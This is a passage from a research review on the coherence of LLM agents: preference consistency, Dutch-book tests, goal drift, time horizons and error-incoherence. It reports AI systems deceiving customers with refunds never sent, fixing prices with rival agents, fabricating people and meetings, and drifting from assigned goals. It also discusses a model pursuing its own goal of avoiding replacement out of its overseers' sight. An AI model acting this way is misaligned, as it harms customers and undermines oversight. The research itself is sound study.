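*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇.

Ajayi and colleagues give two examples:

| Tier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
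|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second curve fails only because the fifth tier does slightly worse than the fourth. In the experiment itself, the smallest possible fall was 0.05, or one choice in 20.

With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produced 3,000 curves. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed this share of them:

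| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped at every size, and Nano with reasoning beat Standard without it. Size mattered less, since Mini beat the larger Standard model both with and without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best result of any model, at 80.1%.

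When choosing directly between two tiers of the same ladder, the models usually chose the higher one. GPT-5.4 Standard did so 99% of the time. It was inconsistent only when it compared each tier with something unrelated.

### How both studies can be right

The two studies use very different standards. A curve passes the ladder test only if it does not fall at any of its six steps. If each step has the same independent chance of avoiding a fall, Mini's 74.3% pass rate implies that about 95% of its steps were in order, and Standard's 41.3% without reasoning implies about 86%. Seven different win rates in random order would have a 1 in 5,040 chance of passing.

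Less strict measures show that the models did respond to the tiers, though not in perfect order. For each curve, Ajayi and colleagues found the closest curve without reversals, which on average accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates. The tier also helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back, on about 95% of ladders.

This fits the earlier finding of fewer than 1% circles. Three outcomes drawn from a long, varied list are often far apart, such as a kayak, an asteroid strike and a fall in global poverty. Neighbouring tiers of a ladder are close together, so a small effect of wording can reverse them. A model may not distinguish some neighbouring tiers at all, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge, and in that case a fall reflects the ladder more than the model. A model that ranks distant outcomes well but close ones poorly would do well in the first study and badly in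 the second.

Many failures also couldn't be exploited to take a model's money. In the failing example, the model is close to indifferent at both the fourth and fifth tiers. Its preferences would be clearly circular only if it usually chose the fourth tier over a statement and the statement over the fifth tier, but chose the fifth tier over the fourth. The share of curves that pass does not distinguish circular preferences from trivial dips. Ajayi and colleagues report that models usually chose decisively, with win rates near 0 or 1, so some of the failures are probably serious.

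The test is lenient in one respect, because a completely flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score partly because it had curves that hardly rose from tier to tier. Reasoning also reduced the share of GPT-5.4's curves with a statistically reliable trend (for example, from 86% to 77% for Nano). Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from models responding to the tiers less often.

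The studies disagree about scale. Mazeika and colleagues found a strong overall trend with scale across many models, from very small to very large. In the ladder test, however, the small Llama 3.1 8B passed 60% of curves, slightly more than GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning. Scale seems to give a model a rough ranking, but there is little evidence that it also makes the fine details consistent.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version would be especially useful for judging the argument from GPT-3. The base version of GLM-4.5 passed only 10% of curves, compared with 80% for the post-trained version without reasoning. But the researchers scored the base model by its exact probabilities instead of counting its choices, so even a tiny drop in probability could make a curve fail. The two versions were almost equal when scored by how close their curves were to one without reversals.

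### How a crowd of consistent authors can contradict itself

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that scaling will never make a next-word predictor fully consistent. In his example, a predictor ranks three options from best to worst, giving a probability of 40% to the ranking *A*, *B*, *C*, and 20% each to *B*, *C*, *A*, to *C*, *A*, *B* and to *C*, *B*, *A*. When asked to choose between two options, it gives its most probable answer. It therefore chooses *A* over *B*, *B* over *C*, and *C* over *A*, because each of those answers has a probability of 60%.

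The model chooses *A* over *B* because the rankings that put *A* above *B* have a total probability of 60%. It chooses *B* over *C* and *C* over *A* for the same reason, so its choices form a circle even though every ranking it considers is consistent. The same thing can happen when consistent voters decide by majority, which is known as Condorcet's paradox.

This makes the 7ujun argument more precise, since each ranking could belong to a different character. The preferences stop being circular once one ranking has more than half the probability, as it would if a prompt or post-training settled which character is speaking.

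*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) makes a similar point about beliefs. Suppose two authors each write half of a text, and one always asserts a claim while the other always denies it. Each has a recognisable style that the other sometimes uses. A perfect predictor of this text might give the claim a probability of 60% after a question in one style and 40% after the same question in the other. Someone could then sell the predictor a $1 bet on the claim for 60 cents, buy one back for 40 cents, and make 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

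Training can make a model's answers more consistent if it compares them across different wordings, but more data of the same kind would not help. Dragonevskiy trained small models against an opponent that looked for profitable bets, which reduced contradictions between a claim and its negation by a factor of about 100. But in half of the first runs, the models became consistent by giving uninformative answers. Adding a training term that rewarded accurate confidence fixed this.

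### Betting against a model's probabilities

An agent that plans under uncertainty needs consistent probabilities as well as consistent preferences. Inconsistent probabilities expose it to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, just as inconsistent preferences expose it to a money pump.

Goldstein shows how a predictor could fall for one. Events *A* and *B* cannot both happen, and the predictor considers three hypotheses about how likely they are:

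| | Probability of the hypothesis | *A* | *B* | *A* or *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second hypothesis | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third hypothesis | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The weighted averages are consistent, because 21% and 25% add up to 46%. But a predictor that gives its most probable answer gives 30% for *A*, 40% for *B* and 30% for "*A* or *B*". If it uses these answers as prices for bets that pay $100, it will buy bets on *A* and *B* for a total of $70 and sell a bet on "*A* or *B*" for $30. It loses $40 whatever happens, because if either event happens, it receives $100 on one bet and pays $100 on another, and if neither happens, nobody pays.

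Goldstein acknowledges most of the argument's limits. It applies only when the predictor answers each question separately, because a predictor with its earlier answers in context can make the next one fit them. It also assumes that the predictor spreads its probability over several hypotheses, which Goldstein expects because the predictor learned to match varied text. There is less reason to expect this of post-trained models, since reinforcement learning rewards correct answers whether or not they resemble the training text. A model that reasons before answering can also work out the weighted average first.

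Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how large a guaranteed profit a bettor could make from real models' probabilities. They gave 15 models a stock's returns over the past 60 days and asked, in separate sessions, how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. A program then searched for the set of bets with the highest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. A profit of zero means the probabilities are consistent.

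In one case involving a stock, a model gave probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges, but 81.67% to the two combined. The two parts add up to 78.33%, which is 3.34 percentage points too low. At those odds, someone who split $1 equally across three bets, buying one on each part and selling one on the whole, would make about 1.1 cents whatever the stock did.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Irrelevant remarks could make answers much less consistent. GPT-OSS-120B's answers became less consistent when the person asking mentioned that they had had coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%. A guess from someone who admitted knowing little about forecasting had one of the largest effects.

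When they asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 ranges in one question, the inconsistency almost vanished, as Goldstein would predict. But when they repeated the separate questions five times, 95% of the answers were identical every time. A model that spread its probability over many answers would not repeat itself that reliably, so his mechanism probably explains little of this model's inconsistency.

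Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which is harder to satisfy when the model has to infer a hidden fact. If *z* stands for the possible states of that fact, the law is

P(*X*) = Σ_z P(*z*) P(*X* | *z*).

Potash asked models for related probabilities separately and checked whether a model's direct answer matched the one implied by its other answers. One question was whether a textile plant would close. A newspaper had reported that it would not, and the model could judge from past reports whether the newspaper was careful. The correct probability that it was careful was 25.8%. The plant had an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper was careful and a 37.4% chance if it was careless, so the overall chance of closing was 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%.

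The answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gaps, especially on questions that linked several claims and described the evidence only in words.

Potash also reworded some questions to separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but Gemini's often persisted. An agent that checks its work by asking again will not find a contradiction that appears every time. Within each model, answers were less accurate where the gaps were larger.

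Models that reasoned for longer did not have smaller gaps, and the gaps did not shrink when the same model reasoned for longer about a reworded question. This is consistent with the ladder results, which compared reasoning with no reasoning, because some reasoning may help a lot while more adds little.

### How much consistency a plan needs

Suppose an agent organising a conference has circular preferences among three venues. It prefers the university to the hotel, the hotel to the museum, and the museum to the university. If it reconsiders after every booking and pays a $200 cancellation fee each time it switches, it will spend $600 to return to the venue it started with, and may run out of money before the conference.

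The agent can avoid this by booking one venue and treating the decision as settled. Bratman thought intentions work this way, and philosophers call the approach resolute choice. Goldstein suggests that a language model could do much the same when its earlier choices are in its context. After booking the hotel, the agent hires a caterer, invites the speakers, prints the programme and holds the conference, although no utility function describes its preferences among the venues.

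The agent succeeds because at every step it prefers a conference at any of the three venues to no conference. Inconsistent probabilities need not stop it either. If it estimates a 78% chance of filling the hall when asked one way and 82% when asked another, it will probably book the same hall. Circular preferences are more serious when one of the options is giving up. If the agent prefers holding the conference to cancelling it, cancelling it to paying the caterer's deposit, and paying the deposit to losing the conference, it may abandon the job halfway even if its persona never changes.

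## Keeping to a goal through a long task

An agent with fully consistent preferences may still fail to hold the conference because of drift or execution failure. Researchers have looked for both by giving agents long tasks and recording where they go wrong.

### The first agents in a loop

In March 2023 the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, free software that ran GPT-4 in a loop. A user typed in a role and up to five goals. The software asked GPT-4 for a plan, a criticism of the plan and a command, such as a web search. It then carried out the command and showed GPT-4 the result. AutoGPT rarely finished anything complicated. It repeated searches and split jobs into more and more subtasks, while the user paid for every step.

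One anonymous user called their copy ChaosGPT and gave it goals that included destroying humanity. It looked up the most powerful nuclear weapons, posted about them on Twitter, and got no further. ChaosGPT kept to its villainous role well enough but couldn't turn the goal into steps that worked, so it is a better example of execution failure than of the persona-switching in the 7ujun argument.

### How small errors add up

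Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, its mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. It then completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

Sinha and colleagues turn this around to ask how long a task can be before the success rate falls to some level *s*:

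*H*ₛ = ln *s* / ln *p*.

An agent that is 90% reliable per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% reliability, the task can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9%, about 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look like almost no progress on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Slow progress in short tests therefore can't support premise 4, the claim that the obstacle will last as systems improve.

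The formula underestimates the success rate of an agent that corrects its errors. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its success rate over 100 steps rises to about 90%. Repeating the whole task can also help. An agent with a 37% chance of success has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, which is enough if it can tell which attempt worked. In programming, the agent can find out by running tests, but some tasks, such as sending an important email, allow only one attempt.

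The formula can also be too optimistic, because one mistake may make the next more likely. In the running-total task that Sinha and colleagues used, the prompt supplied the plan and the facts, so the models only had to carry out the plan. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But without reasoning before each answer, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. An agent that stayed 99% reliable on each turn would have had an 86% chance. The models' earlier errors were only part of the cause, because accuracy also fell as the text grew longer even when it contained no errors.

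Reasoning also made a large difference here. When the researchers asked for many steps in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. The models that failed had the plan in their context throughout, so their failures aren't evidence that they couldn't plan or had lost the goal.

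### From a constant half-life to a falling failure rate

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, instead measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR (2026) explains that it has each model attempt about 230 tasks, usually eight times each, and fits the curve

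P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, since it may finish in ten minutes.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simpler curve. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a human would need for the task, its success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, called the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This is the formula *p*ⁿ with minutes in place of steps, and it fitted METR's early data well.

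Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord credits Gus Hamilton with showing that the failure rate falls over the course of a task. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 2^(−(*t* / *h*)ᵏ).

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original half-life. If *k* is below 1, an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, at around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The formula then gives these success rates for agents with the same 50% horizon:

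| Length of task | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | Typical AI agent (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents do much better on tasks well beyond their horizon than the simple arithmetic implies, though not as well as people with the same horizon would. Newer models failed less at every stage, but the value of *k*, and so the shape of their curve, hardly changed.

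The data can't show that agents settle into a task and recover from their mistakes, because they compare different tasks and don't follow one attempt minute by minute. If some short tasks happen to need a skill that a model lacks, its success rate on short tasks will be lower. Its success rate will then fall less steeply as tasks get longer, even if no attempt becomes less likely to fail as it goes on.

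METR found that failures on easy tasks have a surprisingly large effect on its horizon estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR altered the results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, although the altered results were strictly better. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

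### Trading stocks under pressure

An agent that fails a task may have made a mistake or stopped pursuing the goal, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two. An agent managed an imaginary firm's portfolio in a simulation where each step was one quarter of trading. Its prompt gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some stocks suited the assigned goal and others suited a competing one, such as profit, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following.

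To put pressure on the agent's goal, the researchers sent it news of rivals' success and emails from unhappy stakeholders, none of which explicitly told it to change its goal. In other runs, they told it to pursue profit temporarily so that it could cut emissions later, and checked whether it switched back once the fund had reached a set size.

They scored drift against a baseline run with no pressure. Let φ be the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks suited to its assigned goal. Then

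drift through action = φ(baseline) − φ(test), or 0 if this is negative.

An agent that invests 80% of its money in low-emission stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. A separate score for drift through inaction measured how many of the profit-seeking stocks the agent failed to sell after it should have switched back.

When the prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted from it under pressure. Models told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37, and those told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling a model that this was its "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

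Switching back was harder, even with that stronger wording. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also drifted more as that phase grew longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right stocks in all 240 of its runs, even after 64 steps of profit-seeking, and held its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. Its only lapse was a slight failure to sell old stocks in the hardest conditions. The other models were also worse at selling stocks they should no longer own than at choosing which ones to buy.

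The length of the text explains little of this drift. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, the models drifted much less. When they kept the phase but replaced the models' own messages with random text, the models drifted more as the random text accumulated. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. Sonnet also began to buy some wrong stocks when it took over a history written by GPT-4o mini, which resembles the effect of past errors in the running-total task.

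When told simply to maximise profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted towards low emissions more than the two smaller models did, with drift scores above 0.9. This result is evidence against the idea that drift is a weakness of less capable models. The emails were most effective when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, qualities that post-training encourages. The stronger models may have given up the assigned goal because another goal mattered more to the assistant character. However, Arike and colleagues could not rule out that the emails in this version were simply more persuasive.

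They also advised against using their simulation to compare later models, since it was already too easy for Sonnet. The experiment is best read as evidence that goal drift was common in early 2025 and that one model showed almost none of it in this setting.

### Unable or unwilling

An agent can also hold a goal and pursue it half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has towards a given goal. For a model with policy π and ability *c*, on a task with reward *R*,

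GD = (E[*R*(π)] − E[*R*(random)]) / (E[*R*(best use of *c*)] − E[*R*(random)]).

Here E is the average. A score of 0 means the model does no better than choosing at random, and 1 means it does as well as its abilities allow. A weak model that makes full use of its abilities can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower by choosing two blocks from a set, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10% per measurement. The researchers separately tested how well the model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always measured that well. With four blocks to choose from, picking two at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average. If the simulated towers average 16.8 cm and the model's real towers average 15.9 cm, the model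 has made half of the improvement it could have made over random choice, so its score is 0.5.

Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead without doing so. Longer text didn't account for the decline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full marks. The models ranked in much the same order across tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting property of a model. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of what it could do.

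This counts as unwillingness only if the models understood how the parts of the job fitted together. The researchers checked the transcripts and found that the models nearly always did. But post-training may also have taught the models to answer briefly and finish promptly, in which case a model that stops measuring is pursuing a different goal. Because the test covers only the goal in the prompt, a low score can mean either that a model has little drive to pursue any goal or that it has a competing one.

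### Running a shop

Longer trials give an agent more time to go wrong. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent ran a simulated vending machine. It started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It found suppliers, ordered stock by email, set prices and had the machine refilled. None of these jobs is difficult, but a run could last 2,000 messages and use about 25 million tokens. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but could keep notes about the rest.

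Each model had five runs, and the results varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the job. The model's worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and so could not restock the machine. It wrote to imaginary executives about a critical failure, announced that it had closed the business, and then tried to contact the FBI because the daily fee was still leaving its account.

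This began as an execution failure, when the agent misread a delivery date, and turned into drift, since by the end the agent was no longer trying to sell anything. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the agent's history exceeded its context window, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them. In its successful runs, Sonnet wrote a summary every day but never read any of them.

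Andon Labs, the company behind the test, later made it harder. *AutoVend* (2026) describes Vending-Bench 2, which covers a simulated year, and a version called Arena, in which several competing agents each run a vending machine. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of about $8,000 over the simulated year. Its prompt told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised customers refunds that it didn't send, and in Arena it agreed on prices with its rivals. It made a steady profit, as one would want from a coherent agent, but it was also consistently dishonest.

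Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same job with a real shop in *Project Vend*, which Anthropic described in June 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran the small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15.

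At the end of March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, it became annoyed and threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff replied that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius sent a series of alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after noticing that the date was 1 April. Its notes recorded an imaginary meeting at which security staff explained that, as a joke, someone had altered it to think it was a person.

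This striking change of persona happened in a real deployment without anyone asking for it. Yet the new persona, which took itself for a person, kept trying to do the old one's job of running the shop, much as the reader who compared GPT-3 to a crowd predicted. It promised to make the shop's deliveries, although it had no body and could not make them. Over the month, the persona switch harmed the business less than bad pricing did.

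In December 2025 Anthropic described a second phase, with newer Claude models, better tools for tracking costs and customers, and shops in other cities. The business now rarely had a week in which it lost money. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. A second agent, appointed as chief executive to keep Claudius disciplined, helped less, and the two sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about eternal transcendence. Staff could still talk Claudius into poor deals, though this shows poor judgement more than a failure to keep to a goal.

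### Time horizons in late 2026

The newest models had outgrown METR's old tasks, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore used new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. At the current pace, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, which by a simple calculation would require the error rate per step to fall by nine-tenths.

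The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Recent progress is more impressive because it has come in the harder range.

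A model that succeeds half the time is also far from reliable. If *k* were still about 0.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about a minute and a half. Ord notes that METR's type of curve gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long, or half an hour here, and that the data don't show which curve is right. The difference matters a great deal to someone who needs a plan to work at the first attempt, but much less to someone who can check the result and try again.

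Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that horizons extrapolated from METR's trend, at 80% success, were 33 and 41 times as long as OpenAI's and Google's internal figures. Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation, but the comparison is still a good reason not to treat 27 hours as a measure of office work in general.

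### Assigned goals and a model's own

A model that completes a task of this length has kept to the goal for as long as the task required, even if it changed its tone, contradicted itself or made mistakes along the way. Failed attempts are harder to interpret, because a model may fail from lack of skill while still pursuing the goal. The success rate is therefore a lower bound on how often models keep to an assigned goal, and the true rate could be much higher. This is strong evidence against premise 4 for checkable work that takes a person about a day. The evidence is weaker for projects that take months or in which other people are trying to change the agent's mind.

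The tasks also give the agent a lot of help. The goal is written in the prompt, the agent can usually test its work as it goes, and everything around it concerns the same job. A goal the model had of its own, such as avoiding replacement, would have none of this help. Nobody would restate it at the start of each run, and the model would have to pursue it alongside its assigned work, perhaps without leaving notes that people could read. METR's time horizons don't measure whether a model has such a goal or could keep to one under those conditions, and Arike et al. and Everitt et al. tested only goals that they had put in the prompt.

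However, a model that can recover from errors and return to an assigned goal after a long detour could use the same abilities to pursue a goal it acquired in training. Arike and colleagues recommend that later research examine how far their findings apply to such goals.

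## Whether errors become more random as models improve

Longer time horizons show that models fail less often, but not whether their remaining failures are consistent. A model could fail in the same way every time, as it might if it were skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, or in a different way each time. If better models mostly fail in different ways, some of the incoherence that the 7ujun interviewee saw in GPT-3 might last.

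### The hot mess thesis

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. He pointed out that people, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, have inconsistent goals and often undermine their own efforts, which he called being a hot mess. His proposal conflicts with the usual stories about dangerous AI, in which a superintelligent system pursues one goal with complete consistency.

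He tested the idea with a small survey, which Hägele, Gema and colleagues describe in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). Four volunteers listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human organisations, 60 entities in all. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single, self-consistent set of goals could explain what each one did. None of them knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

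The survey measured the opinions of eleven people, who agreed much less about coherence than about intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that they may also have found the goals of more intelligent entities harder to identify. A reader on the forum LessWrong later objected that the coherence question conflated having one simple goal with having parts that don't work against each other. A thermostat has a simpler goal than Google, but Google is much better at carrying out a plan.

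Even if the thesis is true, cleverer systems could still achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a system's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that measure, a system with ten times another's ability but half its coherence would be five times as effective.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who included Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much individual results differ from that average:

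Error = Bias² + Variance.

Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error.

A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0%, and one whose errors have no consistent direction scores 100%. The measure is based on outcome variance, but it also depends on how much consistent error the model makes. It can therefore rise while the model becomes more reliable:

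| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Improved model | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 80% |

The improved model has a quarter of the error and varies less than half as much. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias fell faster than its variance.

The measure is easiest to interpret for programming tasks, where Hägele and colleagues counted each automated test of the model's code as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the code passes a test in a share *p* of runs, then

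Error = 1 − *p*, Bias² = (1 − *p*)², Variance = *p*(1 − *p*).

For a single test, error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals the pass rate, *p*. This is also the chance that a second attempt would succeed after a first one failed. The squared bias is the chance that two independent attempts would both fail.

For multiple-choice questions, they used a split based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *y* gives all the probability to the correct answer and *f* is the model's distribution over the answers in one run, then

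Error = *D*_KL(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + E[*D*_KL(*f̄* ‖ *f*)],

where *f̄* is a geometric average of the model's distributions over all runs. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance.

### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family in summer 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about a model's attitude to things like being switched off. They collected at least 30 samples for each question.

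They sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, or by how many actions it took. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions, for every model and kind of task they measured this way. On the science questions, Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones made fewer errors.

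Some safety questions were open-ended, so they had no correct answer against which to measure bias. For these, the researchers measured only how much the answers differed in meaning, and this variation also generally rose with length. In one example, Sonnet 4 switched on almost every try between two answers to a multiple-choice question about being disconnected. The researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable in the set.

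Two methods reduced error-incoherence. One was averaging several answers, which the researchers tested with o4-mini on the science questions. As statistical theory predicts, averaging *E* answers divided the variance by *E* and did not change the bias. For the improved model in the table above, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.08 to 0.02 and error-incoherence from 80% to 50%. Averaging 16 would cut error-incoherence to 20%. An agent usually can't do this with its actions, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

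The other method was to raise the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer. This slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, whereas errors were more varied when a model happened to think for longer. Length alone is therefore unlikely to cause the more varied errors. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help models go back and correct their mistakes, but they did not establish the mechanism.

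### Larger models on easy and hard questions

To test the effect of size, the researchers grouped the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not show the rise.

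The effect of size was clearer in an artificial test. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster than variance as size increased. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

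Variance means something different in this test because it came from using 4,096 different starting points. The networks always chose their most probable token, so each would have followed the same path every time from the same starting point. The variance therefore doesn't show that a larger network would behave less consistently if it repeated one task.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, objected that the researchers emphasised the exceptions. Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose only slightly in the hardest, and the rises for Qwen3 looked like noise. Sohl-Dickstein replied in the comments that the balance of evidence depends on how one weighs the experiments, since incoherence clearly rose in both the survey and the artificial test. But neither measured a language model's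 repeated attempts at the same task. The results from language models support only the weaker conclusion, which Sohl-Dickstein also drew, that larger models' errors aren't consistently less varied.

### How accuracy alone can raise the score

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more basic problem when they reanalysed the multiple-choice data. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in a share *g* of runs and its most common answer in a share *m*. When each run produces a single letter, error-incoherence is approximately

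(1 − *m*) / (1 − *g*).

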